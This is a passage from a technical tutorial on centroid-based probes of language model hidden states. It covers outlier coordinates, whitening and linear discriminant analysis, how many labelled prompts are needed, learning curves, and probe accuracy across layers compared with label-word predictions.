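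Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, looked for last-layer coordinates with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. They found 4 to 38 such coordinates, out of 3,584 to 5,120, in each of eight models. Most of these coordinates were not outliers in earlier layers, so an experimenter who rescales the hidden states should compute the scales separately for each layer.

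The models use these coordinates to predict the next token. When Macocco and colleagues set them to zero in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, its accuracy fell from 49.2% to 41.8%. In most of the models, the coordinates help to favour common words such as "the". A probe may still do better by giving them less weight, because a coordinate that helps predict common words doesn't necessarily help identify a positive film review.

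Massive activations are related, but they occur only at particular tokens. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) describes them as very large values in a few coordinates of the first token or of other tokens with little meaning. According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), they arise in the MLP of one layer, where the values grow several hundredfold, and the residual stream carries them through later layers.

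Probes usually read the last token, which avoids the first one. But Macocco and colleagues include punctuation marks among the affected tokens, so it's worth checking the colon. A massive activation that appears at the colon in every prompt acts mostly as an offset, but if it appears in only some prompts, those prompts can dominate their class's centroid.

### One noisy coordinate

A single large coordinate can spoil the running example. Suppose the hidden states have a third coordinate that has a standard deviation of 10 and carries no information about the label. Sampling error puts the positive centroid at 50 on this coordinate and the negative one at 47. With three prompts per class, the difference between the centroids has a standard deviation of about 8, so a gap of 3 could easily arise by chance.

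The test state is now (3,2,40). Its squared distances are

$$\text{positive: } 1 + 0 + 100 = 101 \qquad \text{negative: } 4 + 4 + 49 = 57$$

and the probe gives the wrong answer. The first two coordinates still favour "positive" by 1 against 8, but the third outweighs them. Dividing the third coordinate by 10 turns its values into 5.0, 4.7 and 4.0. The squared distances become $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$ and $4 + 4 + 0.49 = 8.49$, so the correct label wins again.

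Centring the vectors at the midpoint and using cosine doesn't solve this, since with two classes it gives the same boundary as Euclidean distance. Ordinary cosine happens to get the right answer here, with 0.9999 for the correct class and 0.9980 for the other, because the noisy coordinate also has the large offset. If that coordinate varied around zero instead, with values of 1.5, −1.5 and −8.5, cosine would also choose the wrong class, with 0.07 for the correct class and 0.59 for the other.

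One remedy is to standardise the hidden states by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of how similar words are. It requires estimating only two numbers per coordinate, so it is practical even with few prompts.

*Ablating Archetypes* objects that standardising treats the coordinate axes as special, although the axes of the residual stream are arbitrary. The outlier coordinates show that the axes aren't always interchangeable in practice. But if the noise lay along a direction that combined hundreds of coordinates, no single coordinate would stand out, and dividing each by its own standard deviation would leave most of the problem in place.

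### Whitening and linear discriminant analysis

Whitening handles noise in any direction. It starts from the within-class covariance matrix, which pools the scatter of all $N$ training states around the centroids of their own $K$ classes:

$$S = \frac{1}{N-K}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_i - c_{y_i})(h_i - c_{y_i})^\top$$

The next step is to multiply every state by a matrix $W$ with $W^\top W = S^{-1}$. After this transformation the within-class variance is 1 in every direction. The centroids of the transformed states are just $Wc_y$, and the ordinary squared distance to them is

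$$\lVert Wh - Wc_y\rVert^2 = (h-c_y)^\top S^{-1}(h-c_y)$$

which is the squared Mahalanobis distance. As in the Euclidean case, the only quadratic term, $h^\top S^{-1}h$, is the same for every class and cancels. For two classes the remaining weights are $S^{-1}(c_1 - c_0)$, the same weights as in Fisher's discriminant function.

For the six original training states in the running example, the calculation gives

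$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.25 \\ -0.25 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad S^{-1}(c_1-c_0) \approx (2.84,\,-0.65)$$

The Euclidean weights were (3,−2). The second coordinate scatters more within the classes, so whitening gives it much less weight. This changes the label of the state (3,4) from "negative" to "positive". Its squared Euclidean distances to the positive and negative centroids are 5 and 4, but its squared Mahalanobis distances are 2.58 and 4.13.

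This rule is closely related to linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical classifier. Linear discriminant analysis assumes that the states of each class follow a normal distribution around their own mean $c_y$, with one covariance matrix $S$ for all the classes. Under that assumption, the logarithm of the probability density of $h$ in class $y$ is

$$\log p(h \mid y) = -\tfrac12(h-c_y)^\top S^{-1}(h-c_y) + \text{constant}$$

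By Bayes' rule, the most probable class is the one with the highest value of this expression plus $\log \pi_y$, where $\pi_y$ is the share of class $y$ among all cases. Expanding the square and dropping the terms that don't depend on the class leaves the score

$$\delta_y(h) = c_y^\top S^{-1}h - \tfrac12\,c_y^\top S^{-1}c_y + \log \pi_y$$

If the classes are equally common, the last term is also the same for every class, so the class with the nearest centroid in Mahalanobis distance gets the highest score. A centroid probe on whitened states is then exactly linear discriminant analysis. If 90% of the cases are positive, linear discriminant analysis, unlike the centroid probe, adds $\log 9 \approx 2.2$ to the difference between the positive and negative scores, which moves the boundary toward the negative centroid.

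Some methods compute the covariance around the overall mean instead of around each class's centroid. This doesn't change the predictions when there are two classes, but with more classes it gives less weight to the directions in which the centroids differ most, so it is no longer equivalent to linear discriminant analysis.

### Shrinkage and principal components

Whitening requires estimating $S$, which is difficult. For hidden states with 4,096 coordinates, $S$ has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With 32 prompts in two classes, the training states scatter around their centroids in at most 30 directions. The measured variance in the other directions is zero, so the estimate of $S$ has no inverse.

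Even with enough prompts to make the covariance matrix invertible, some directions will have a very small measured variance by chance. Whitening divides by this variance, so it magnifies small, meaningless differences along those directions.

Shrinkage mixes the measured covariance with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

$$S_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,S + \lambda\,\bar{s}\,I$$

Here $\bar{s}$ is the average variance, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives full whitening, and $\lambda = 1$ gives the same predictions as Euclidean distance. With $\bar{s} = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, a direction with a measured variance of 0.0001 gets a new variance of about 0.1. Squared differences along that direction are then multiplied by about 10 instead of 10,000.

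This protection makes the probe less accurate if the small variance is real. Suppose the two centroids differ by 0.05 along that direction, and the states of each class have a standard deviation of only 0.01. The centroids are then five standard deviations apart, so the classes hardly overlap. Full whitening gives a squared distance of 25 along this direction, while shrinkage reduces it to about 0.025, so the direction that best separates the classes has almost no effect on the probe's predictions.

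A second approach keeps only the leading principal components, the directions along which the training states vary most. Whitening a few dozen of these requires estimating far fewer parameters. The two methods also combine well. Rana, for example, kept 128 components and shrank the variance of each 10% toward the average variance.

Principal component analysis does not use the labels, so it can drop the informative directions. In the example with the noisy third coordinate, that coordinate has a variance of about 100 and makes up most of the first component. Keeping only this component would remove nearly all the label information.

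Sun and colleagues found a milder version of this with 30 personas that chat models played in long conversations. They identified the persona from the nearest training states rather than from centroids, and measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Keeping ten principal components lowered the AUC from 0.771 to 0.749 in Llama, from 0.556 to 0.519 in Qwen and from 0.574 to 0.537 in Mistral. Other settings from 1 to 50 components did not improve it either.

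Removing the leading components can help when they are mostly noise. Parupudi removed ten of them from nine models in which a single coordinate held more than 1% of the variance, and the average correlation between cosine and the correct similarity of two sentences rose from 0.32 to 0.42. In ten other models, with more evenly spread variance, the same step lowered the correlation by 0.014. Large variance alone therefore doesn't show whether a direction is useful. The experimenter has to test this on labelled prompts, for example by holding back some of the training prompts to choose $\lambda$ and the number of components.

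### Euclidean distance against cosine in practice

Cho and colleagues compared Euclidean distance with cosine in an appendix to *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*. They repeated their main experiment with cosine on Llama 2-6.9B and GPT2-XL, using the same ten datasets. The two functions gave similar macro F1 scores, with no statistically significant difference.

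The choice of hidden states may explain part of this result. Hidden Calibration uses the final states that the model feeds to its output layer. Both models normalise these states first, which makes their lengths more similar. If the centroids also have similar lengths, the two rules have nearly the same boundary. Raw hidden states from a middle layer can vary more in length. The tasks were also short classification problems with a single template each, so the states' lengths probably differed less than they would across long or varied prompts. The experiment didn't include the dot product or whitening.

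Sun and colleagues provide some evidence from late-layer states without this final normalisation, taken during conversations of up to 15 turns. The AUC of their nearest-neighbour classifier changed by at most 0.02 when they used Euclidean distance instead of cosine similarity. But within each model, the standard deviation of the states' norms was only about 10% of the mean, so a large difference was unlikely. A trained linear probe did much better than either version.

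Parupudi compared 19 similarity functions on sentence pairs. In the nine models with concentrated variance, Euclidean distance was 0.006 below cosine in rank correlation, and the raw dot product was 0.152 below it. Manhattan distance, which adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, was 0.028 above cosine, and comparing only the rank order of the coordinates was 0.053 above it. Both limit the influence of a single large coordinate. In the other ten models, no function beat cosine by a useful margin. The gains may be smaller for centroid probes, because a centroid is an average and so contains less noise than a single sentence's vector.

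### Which function to try first

Negative Euclidean distance is a sensible starting point. It requires no estimates beyond the centroids, an offset shared by all hidden states doesn't affect it, and its results can be compared with those of Hidden Calibration. The raw dot product is a poor choice unless the centroids have nearly equal lengths, because it favours longer centroids.

The most useful result to report beside the unwhitened accuracy is the accuracy after whitening with shrinkage, or after standardising each coordinate if there are too few prompts to estimate a covariance matrix. If accuracy rises substantially, the layer probably carries label information that a few high-variance directions masked. If it falls, the covariance estimate may be poor, or the label may depend on directions that whitening scaled down.

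With three or more classes, it is worth adding cosine similarity computed after subtracting the average of the centroids. With two classes, this gives the same result as Euclidean distance, so ordinary cosine is more informative. A large gap between the results of ordinary cosine and Euclidean distance suggests that vector lengths are affecting the predictions.

Reporting the share of variance in the largest coordinate at each layer also helps, since it takes one line of code and can reveal problems before any probe has run. The means, standard deviations and covariance matrix should come from the training prompts. If the experimenter tries several similarity functions and keeps the best one, that choice should also use only training prompts, for the same reason as the choice of layer.

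## How many labelled prompts are needed

A centroid averaged from 16 prompts only estimates the mean over all possible prompts in the class, so another 16 prompts would give a different centroid. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the difference can be large enough to ruin the probe's predictions.

### The error in a centroid

Let $\mu_y$ be the true mean of class $y$. Each training state is $h_i = \mu_y + \varepsilon_i$, where the deviation $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero and has covariance $\Sigma_y$. The error in the centroid is the average of the $n$ deviations, and its expected squared length is

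$$E\lVert c_y - \mu_y\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} E[\varepsilon_i\cdot\varepsilon_j] = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_y)}{n}$$

If the prompts are independent, the terms with $i \neq j$ are zero on average. The remaining $n$ terms each have mean $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_y)$, the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of the coordinates' variances.

The estimated trace for each class is the sum of the training states' squared distances from their centroid, divided by $n-1$. In the running example, this gives $8/2 = 4$ for the positive class and $4/2 = 2$ for the negative class. With three prompts per class, the centroids' expected squared errors are $4/3 \approx 1.33$ and $2/3 \approx 0.67$. These errors also make the centroids further apart, on average, than the true means. The squared distance between the centroids is 13, so the corrected estimate of the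 true squared distance is $13 - 1.33 - 0.67 = 11$.

Similar prompts reduce the centroid's error less than independent ones do. If the deviations of any two prompts in a class have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected squared error becomes $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_y)\,(\rho + (1-\rho)/n)$. With $\rho = 0.1$, a thousand prompts give a centroid no better than ten independent prompts would. Prompts could be correlated like this if all the positive reviews were about the same few films.

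### Unequal numbers of examples

The error in a centroid also adds to its distance from new states. For a new state $h$, the expected squared distance is

$$E\lVert h - c_y\rVert^2 = \lVert h-\mu_y\rVert^2 + \frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma_y)}{n_y}$$

The last term is larger for the class with fewer examples, so that class's centroid seems too far from every point, and the Euclidean rule favours the other class.

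Suppose the states have 4,096 coordinates, each with a within-class variance of 1, and the true class means are 4 apart. With 100 positive and 10 negative prompts, sampling error adds, on average, about 41 to a new state's squared distance from the positive centroid and 410 to its squared distance from the negative one. The difference of 369 far exceeds the $4^2 = 16$ contributed by the true separation between the classes, so the probe labels practically every new state positive. This happens because the estimated negative centroid is far from the true mean, even though the boundary lies midway between the two estimated centroids.

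The correction is to subtract the extra term from each squared distance and choose the class with the smallest value of

$$\lVert h-c_y\rVert^2 - \frac{\operatorname{tr}(S_y)}{n_y}$$

where $S_y$ is the estimated covariance of class $y$. Hall and Pham (2010), in *Optimal properties of centroid-based classifiers for very high-dimensional data*, call this a scale adjustment and show that it removes the bias exactly on average. It needs at least two examples per class, because one example gives no information about scatter. In the example, it brings the accuracy on both classes to about 64%.

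Using the same number of prompts for every class removes the bias only if the classes scatter equally. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, found that with a few training images per category, a centroid classifier may mistake a coati for a numbat much more often than the reverse. They trace such asymmetries to unequal scatter, which leads the classifier to assign some members of the more scattered category to the other one. The bias shrinks with more examples.

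### From centroid error to accuracy

The simplest case has two classes with equal numbers of examples, true means a distance $D$ apart, and independent normal noise of variance 1 in each of $d$ directions. Take a new state from class 1, $h = \mu_1 + \varepsilon$, and write the centroids as $c_1 = \mu_1 + e_1$ and $c_0 = \mu_0 + e_0$. With $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, half the difference between the squared distances is

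$$\tfrac12\left(\lVert h-c_0\rVert^2 - \lVert h-c_1\rVert^2\right) = \tfrac12 D^2 + \delta\cdot\varepsilon - \delta\cdot e_0 + \varepsilon\cdot(e_1-e_0) + \tfrac12\left(\lVert e_0\rVert^2 - \lVert e_1\rVert^2\right)$$

The probe is right when this is positive. Its average is $D^2/2$, because the other terms average zero. Their variances are:

- $D^2$ for $\delta\cdot\varepsilon$, the new state's own noise along the line between the means
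- $D^2/n$ for $\delta\cdot e_0$, the error of the other centroid along that line
- $2d/n$ for $\varepsilon\cdot(e_1-e_0)$, the chance overlap between the new state's noise and the centroid errors
- $d/n^2$ for the difference in the lengths of the errors

The terms are uncorrelated, so the variances add up. Treating the sum as normally distributed gives

$$\text{accuracy} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{D^2/2}{\sqrt{D^2(1+1/n) + 2d/n + d/n^2}}\right)$$

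where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For $D = 4$, the formula gives these accuracies:

| Examples per class ($n$) | $d = 20$ | $d = 300$ | $d = 4{,}096$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 53% |
| 16 | 96% | 86% | 63% |
| 128 | 98% | 96% | 81% |
| 1,024 | 98% | 98% | 95% |

With unlimited examples, all three columns approach $\Phi(D/2)$, about 98%, because the classes are equally well separated in each. The columns differ only because of noise in the centroids.

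The term $2d/n$ equals $D^2$ when $n = 2d/D^2$. For $D = 4$, this is 512 prompts per class when $d = 4{,}096$ and 2.5 when $d = 20$. Centroid noise causes most of the errors when $n$ is well below this number, and adding prompts hardly helps once $n$ is well above it.

When centroid noise dominates, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to $d/D^4$, so doubling the distance $D$ cuts it by a factor of about 16. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $D = 8$, eight examples per class give 83% accuracy, slightly more than 128 examples per class give with $D = 4$.

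Hall and Pham prove that no classifier can improve on this scaling when the differences between the means look like random noise and the coordinates are only weakly correlated. If only some coordinates carry information about the label, selecting them first can help. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* (2008) shows that when almost any linear rule uses every feature, noise in the centroids can make it perform no better than chance, even if the classes are perfectly separable. The paper recommends using a subset of the features.

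### Counting the directions that matter

Hidden states vary more in some directions than in others, so the number of examples needed depends more on how many directions they vary in than on the vector's length of 4,096. For a general covariance matrix $\Sigma$ shared by both classes, the same derivation replaces $d$ with $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, the sum of the squared variances along the principal components. It also replaces $D^2(1+1/n)$ with $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta\,(1+1/n)$, which measures the noise along the line between the means. If the states have a variance of 1 in 20 directions and almost none in the others, $\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ is about 20, and 16 examples per class are plenty.

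A common way to count these directions is the participation ratio,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{(\operatorname{tr}\Sigma)^2}{\operatorname{tr}(\Sigma^2)}$$

It equals $d$ if the variance is the same in $d$ directions and zero in the rest. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) notes that it is often much smaller than the number of neurons. *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning* (2019) uses learning theory to reach a similar conclusion, that the number of examples needed grows with the intrinsic dimension of the space.

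Sorscher and colleagues nevertheless find that more dimensions make learning from a few examples easier. They hold the total variance fixed, whereas the table holds the variance per direction fixed. With $d = 4{,}096$ and a total variance of 4,096, concentrating all the variance in 20 directions raises the variance in each to about 205. Accuracy with 16 examples per class then falls from 63% to about 51%. A low participation ratio helps only if the remaining directions don't have very large variances. This is one reason the outlier coordinates of some models cause problems.

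A small sample also makes the participation ratio look too low. With 32 prompts in two classes, the measured scatter spans at most 30 directions, so the estimate can't exceed 30 even if the true value is 1,000.

Centroid classifiers can need very few examples when the representations are high-dimensional. Sorscher and colleagues used centroids of an image network's 2,048-dimensional output to tell apart pairs of categories that the network had not seen in training. Accuracy averaged 92.0% with one example per category and 98.6% with five. With an untrained network, it was around 50–65%. *Neural Representational Geometry of Concepts in Large Language Models* applies their theory to several layers of LLaMA-3-8B.

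Using more prompts to compute the centroids does not reduce the noise along the line between the means, $\delta^\top\Sigma\,\delta$. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) likewise separates errors that vanish with more samples from errors that don't. Whitening can reduce the errors that remain.

*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* provides evidence that this persistent noise matters in real models. The experiment randomly rotated each class's scatter around its centroid, which preserved the amount of scatter but removed its alignment with the centroids. Average accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100% in a large image model with 1,000 classes, and from 76.4% to 100% for a set of word classes in Qwen3-32B. Each word class had at least 1,000 examples, so poorly estimated centroids are unlikely to have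 caused the original errors. The formula that assumes equal noise in every direction can therefore overestimate the accuracy eventually reached with many prompts.

### Hidden Calibration from 1 to 128 examples

In *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, Cho and colleagues varied the number of examples per class from 1 to 128. They tested OPT-2.7B on four datasets, which covered restaurant reviews, laptop reviews, news topics and poetry. Every prompt contained four demonstrations, and they repeated each experiment five times. Hidden Calibration improved steadily as the centroids used more examples. Even with one example per class, it beat the methods that compare label-word scores, and those methods didn't benefit from more data.

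Label-word predictions did poorly on these datasets, so a single-example probe could beat them while still making many errors that better centroids would avoid. Beating them therefore doesn't show that one example is enough for a good measurement. The probe kept improving as $n$ grew, which suggests that noise in the centroids was still causing errors at small $n$.

### More examples or more demonstrations

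A labelled review can also be used as another demonstration in the prompt. Cho and colleagues gave ordinary in-context learning extra demonstrations for comparison, but stopped at four per class because of the computation required. The extra demonstrations improved its label-word predictions less than extra examples improved Hidden Calibration.

Labelled examples add computation only once when they are used to compute centroids, but on every query when they are placed in the prompt. Suppose each review takes 40 tokens, so a prompt with four demonstrations and a query has 200. Computing two centroids from 128 examples per class takes 256 runs of this length. Putting the same 256 reviews into the prompt as demonstrations makes every future query about 10,280 tokens long. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so each query then requires about 2,600 times as many comparisons as the short prompt.

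Demonstrations also change the hidden states themselves. Averaging more examples only brings $c_y$ closer to $\mu_y$, without changing the true means or the scatter. Cho and colleagues found that states of the same class moved closer together as $k$ increased. The centroids of different classes sometimes moved closer together too, but less strongly, so the classes overlapped less on balance. GPT2-XL, however, didn't benefit from demonstrations.

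Other changes to the prompt can have a similar effect. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) reports that prompting the model for the task before reading its hidden states made probes significantly more accurate on content moderation, question answering and sentiment classification. The paper hypothesises that such prompts separate the classes better, which should help most when there are few labelled examples. The $D^4$ in the scaling above is a reason to expect this.

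If accuracy is low because the classes overlap, changing the prompt may help even though adding labelled examples would not. The result then applies only to the new prompt. For example, a probe that works when the prompt includes four demonstrations doesn't show that the model separates the classes without them.

### A handful of positive examples

Labels are often scarce for only one class. A developer who wants to detect dishonest answers may have thousands of honest ones but only three confirmed lies. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026; first presented at a NeurIPS 2025 workshop) studied this situation in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*. They compared balanced training sets with sets that had the same few positives and many more negatives.

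One task was to identify spam emails from the hidden states of Gemma-2-9b. The other used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict answers it gives correctly when asked neutrally. The unbalanced sets had 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for MASK. The probes included linear probes, attention probes and a cosine probe, which scores a state by its cosine similarity to the positive centroid minus its similarity to the negative centroid.

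With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised AUC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. These figures average the five probes with the highest AUC, so they are not estimates of the cosine probe's gain.

The simple model above shows why a centroid probe could follow the same pattern. With $n_1$ positives and $n_0$ negatives, the main noise term is $d(1/n_1 + 1/n_0)$ instead of $2d/n$. Adding negatives to a balanced set can at most halve this term, because the error in the positive centroid remains. For $D = 4$ and $d = 300$, with 5 positives, going from 5 to 1,750 negatives raises the expected AUC from 0.83 to 0.90. With 100 positives, going from 100 to 1,750 negatives raises it by only 0.003.

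AUC measures only how well a probe ranks the states, so it doesn't reflect the bias from unequal sample sizes. In the case with 5 positives and 1,750 negatives, the uncorrected Euclidean rule would correctly classify fewer than 1% of new positive states, despite the AUC of 0.90. A case this unbalanced needs the scale adjustment or a threshold set on separate labelled prompts.

The benefit of extra negatives didn't clearly carry over to text-message spam. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages, the extra negatives changed AUC by +0.012 with 1 to 10 positives and by −0.011 with 50 to 150. The share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell in both cases. More negatives improve the centroid for ordinary emails, but that centroid may represent ordinary text messages poorly.

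They also had a language model write additional spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 on average for the five best probes, about as much as doubling the real positives. But the cosine probe got much worse as the share of synthetic emails grew. They suggest this was probably because the synthetic emails were too similar and pulled the centroid toward their own style. Under the formula for correlated prompts, such emails would count as far fewer independent examples.

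### Drawing a learning curve

The number of prompts needed depends on the model, layer and label, so the experimenter has to measure it. A learning curve plots accuracy against the number of examples per class:

1. Set aside a balanced test set and use it for every point.
2. Save the hidden states of all the training prompts.
3. Draw 1 example per class at random, then 2, 4, 8 and so on.
4. Compute the centroids for each draw and measure accuracy on the test set.
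5. Repeat each size with at least 20 random draws, and plot the mean and the spread.

The repeats need no further runs of the model. They matter most when there are few labelled prompts, because one unusual review can then move a centroid a long way. The spread can look too small at the largest sample sizes, because draws of 128 from a pool of 150 share most of their prompts. The test set also adds uncertainty, since an accuracy of 80% on 512 prompts has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points.

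Accuracy on the training prompts is no substitute for accuracy on held-out prompts, because each training state shifts its own class's centroid toward itself. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $n = 16$, the probe would label nearly all its training prompts correctly even if the two classes had identical distributions.

Leaving out one prompt at a time and testing on it avoids this problem, but that prompt's class then has 15 examples while the other class has 16. This puts the correct class at a disadvantage of $4096/15 - 4096/16 \approx 17$. With $D = 4$, this cancels the true difference of 16, and accuracy falls to about 49% instead of 63%. The scale adjustment fixes this too.

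If accuracy is still rising at the largest number of prompts tested, the probe needs more prompts, and its current accuracy underestimates what it could reach. If accuracy has levelled off well above guessing, the layer carries label information and the remaining errors have other causes, such as noise along the line between the centroids or several clusters within a class. More prompts of the same kind won't remove these errors, but whitening or a trained linear probe might.

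A flat curve near 50% is harder to interpret, because accuracy may not have started to rise yet. With $d = 4{,}096$ and $D = 2$, the formula gives 53% at 16 examples per class, which is barely distinguishable from guessing in a test on 512 prompts. The same probe would reach 72% with 1,024 examples per class and 84% with unlimited examples.

A split-half check shows whether the centroid estimates are stable. Each class's prompts are divided into two halves, the mean-difference direction is computed in each half, and the two directions are compared by their cosine. In the simple model, the cosine is about $D^2/(D^2 + 2d/n)$, where $n$ is the number of examples per class in each half. With $D = 4$ and $d = 4{,}096$, that is 0.03 for $n = 16$ and 0.67 for $n = 1{,}024$. A cosine close to 1 rules out too few prompts as the main cause of low accuracy. A cosine near zero can result from too few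 prompts or from class means that don't differ.

If neither more prompts nor the check resolves the question, the experimenter can still report how large a difference the experiment would have detected. With $d = 4{,}096$ and 128 examples per class, an accuracy of 50% is strong evidence against $D = 4$, which would have given 81%, but only weak evidence against $D = 1$, which would have given 52% with this many prompts and 69% with unlimited prompts.

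## What the probe shows across layers and token positions

A centroid probe measures accuracy at a single layer and read-out position. Repeating it at every layer produces a curve that shows roughly where in the network the label becomes readable.

### Reading a curve of accuracy against layer

To draw the curve, the experimenter saves the hidden state after every layer, computes separate centroids for each layer and tests them all on the same held-out prompts. The horizontal axis is the layer number, or the fraction of layers passed when the plot compares models of different depths.

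The plot also needs a line for chance. With $K$ equally common classes, guessing is right $1/K$ of the time. If one class is more common than the others, always predicting that class does better than $1/K$, so its share of the test set is the fairer line. *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* averages over six datasets with 2, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 4 labels, which puts the chance level at

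$$\tfrac16\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac15+\tfrac16+\tfrac14\right) = 32.5\%$$

An accuracy of 49% would mean nothing for film reviews with two labels, but it is well above guessing for this average.

At the prompt's final colon, probe accuracy starts at chance because the colon's embedding is the same in every prompt. Accuracy rises across layers as attention brings in information about the text and the layers separate the classes. Where accuracy plateaus, the later layers neither increase nor reduce the label information that the centroids can use.

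A fall in accuracy is harder to interpret, because later layers can either cancel the label information or add vectors that differ between prompts for reasons unrelated to the label. Suppose two class means are 4 apart and the states scatter with a standard deviation of 1 along the line between them. Accuracy with well-estimated centroids is then $\Phi(2)$, about 98%. If later layers add independent scatter with a standard deviation of 2 along that line, the total standard deviation becomes $\sqrt{1+4} \approx 2.24$ and accuracy drops to 81%, although the class means haven't moved. Whitening can recover some of the lost accuracy if the added vectors also change the states along other directions.

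Small changes in probe accuracy from one layer to the next are often noise. All layers share the same test prompts, so the uncertainty in the difference between two layers depends on the prompts that the probe classifies correctly at only one of them. If that is 10% of 512 prompts, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{0.1/512}$, or 1.4 percentage points, so a one-layer change of 2 points would not be worth explaining.

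### Centroids against label words at the last layer

At the end of the curve, the model's label-word scores and Hidden Calibration's centroids both use the final hidden state.

The main experiment in *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning* covers ten datasets, including reviews, tweets, poems, news and sentence pairs, and six models with 1.6 to 34 billion parameters. The six baselines are the ordinary label-word prediction, three methods that correct the label-word probabilities for bias, and two that use the probabilities of the whole vocabulary. Cho and colleagues gave every method that needed training examples 16 per class, and ran everything five times.

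Hidden Calibration had the best average macro F1, about 20% above the strongest baseline in relative terms. For Llama 2-6.9B with four demonstrations, its average was 60.0, compared with 51.4 for the best baseline and 38.3 for the ordinary prediction.

The averages combine very different results. With four demonstrations, the same model's centroids scored 92.3 on film reviews. Even with eight demonstrations, they scored only 55.8 on a dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. Guessing between the two labels would score about 50. No baseline did better on that dataset, so the low score isn't specific to centroids.

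Two more datasets tested harder conditions. On questions sorted into six types, the centroids of Llama 2-13B reached 75.6, compared with 56.8 for the best baseline. On a hate-speech dataset in which one of four labels covers 87% of the texts, Hidden Calibration's macro F1 was between 20 and 30, depending on the model. Always predicting the common label would give about 23. The two rarest labels cover 0.7% and 1.5% of the texts, so a random sample of 512 would contain only about four and eight examples of them, but each label counts for a quarter of the macro F1.

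### Why the label words can miss

The ordinary prediction uses only the position of $h$ along the direction $u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}$. Classes that are separate in another direction can still overlap along this one.

In the running example, the positive states are (3,1), (5,1) and (4,4), and the negative ones are (1,3), (0,5) and (2,4). If $u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}}$ is (1,1), the positive states score 4, 6 and 8 along that direction and the negative ones score 4, 5 and 6, so no threshold classifies more than four of the six correctly. Along the mean-difference direction (3,−2), the positive states score 7, 13 and 4 and the negative ones score −3, −10 and −2, so a threshold of 1.5 classifies all six correctly.

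Cho and colleagues plotted the same situation for OPT-2.7B, using 2,048 prompts containing restaurant reviews. On the first two principal components, a line halfway between the centroids separated positive from negative reviews much better than the line given by the label words.

Correcting the label-word probabilities doesn't solve this when there are two labels. Some methods multiply the probabilities by constants $A_{\text{pos}}$ and $A_{\text{neg}}$. "Positive" then wins when

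$$(u_{\text{pos}} - u_{\text{neg}})\cdot h > \log\frac{A_{\text{neg}}}{A_{\text{pos}}}$$

which moves the threshold but leaves the direction as it was. (The paper describes these corrections as limited rotations of the boundary, which would be true if they multiplied the scores instead of the probabilities.) Adding constants to the two probabilities also only moves the threshold.

Cho and colleagues measured the problem without choosing a threshold. They estimated the distribution of scores for each class and computed the area that the two curves share. If the classes are equally common, the best guess at any score is the class with the higher curve, so the error rate is at least half the shared area. An overlap of 0.4 therefore means an error rate of at least 20%, however well the experimenter corrects the scores. The overlap was consistently high for label-word scores and much lower for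 centroid scores.

One baseline isolates the effect of the hidden states by computing the centroids from output probabilities over the entire vocabulary instead. For Llama 2-6.9B with four demonstrations, it scored 49.8, about 10 points below Hidden Calibration, so the centroid rule alone doesn't account for the gain. The paper's explanation is that the probabilities are less informative, but the information may still be there and just be hard to use. The unembedding matrix has far more rows than a hidden state has coordinates, so the full set of logits normally determines the hidden state. But distances between probability vectors depend mostly on the few tokens with large probabilities, because softmax shrinks the differences for all other tokens to almost nothing.

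Fedzechkina and colleagues found similar evidence in models that also take images. They asked the models whether an object was in a picture and trained linear probes on the hidden states. The probes recovered nearly every property of the scene, including the colours of background objects not mentioned in the question. Probes trained on only the "Yes" and "No" scores recovered mainly properties that could change the answer, such as how blurred the image was.

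### More demonstrations and tighter clusters

Demonstrations make the label easier to read at the last layer. For OPT-2.7B on laptop reviews, the clusters overlapped heavily without demonstrations and became more distinct as Cho and colleagues added them. Overlap between the classes' centroid scores fell steadily, while overlap between their label-word scores stayed high. The spread within each class shrank more than the distance between centroids, and this difference was greater in larger models.

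The average macro F1 of Hidden Calibration over the ten datasets shows the effect on predictions:

| Demonstrations ($k$) | GPT2-XL | OPT-2.7B | Llama 2-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2 | 49.4 | 46.5 |
| 1 | 47.8 | 48.1 | 53.8 |
| 4 | 47.4 | 54.3 | 60.0 |
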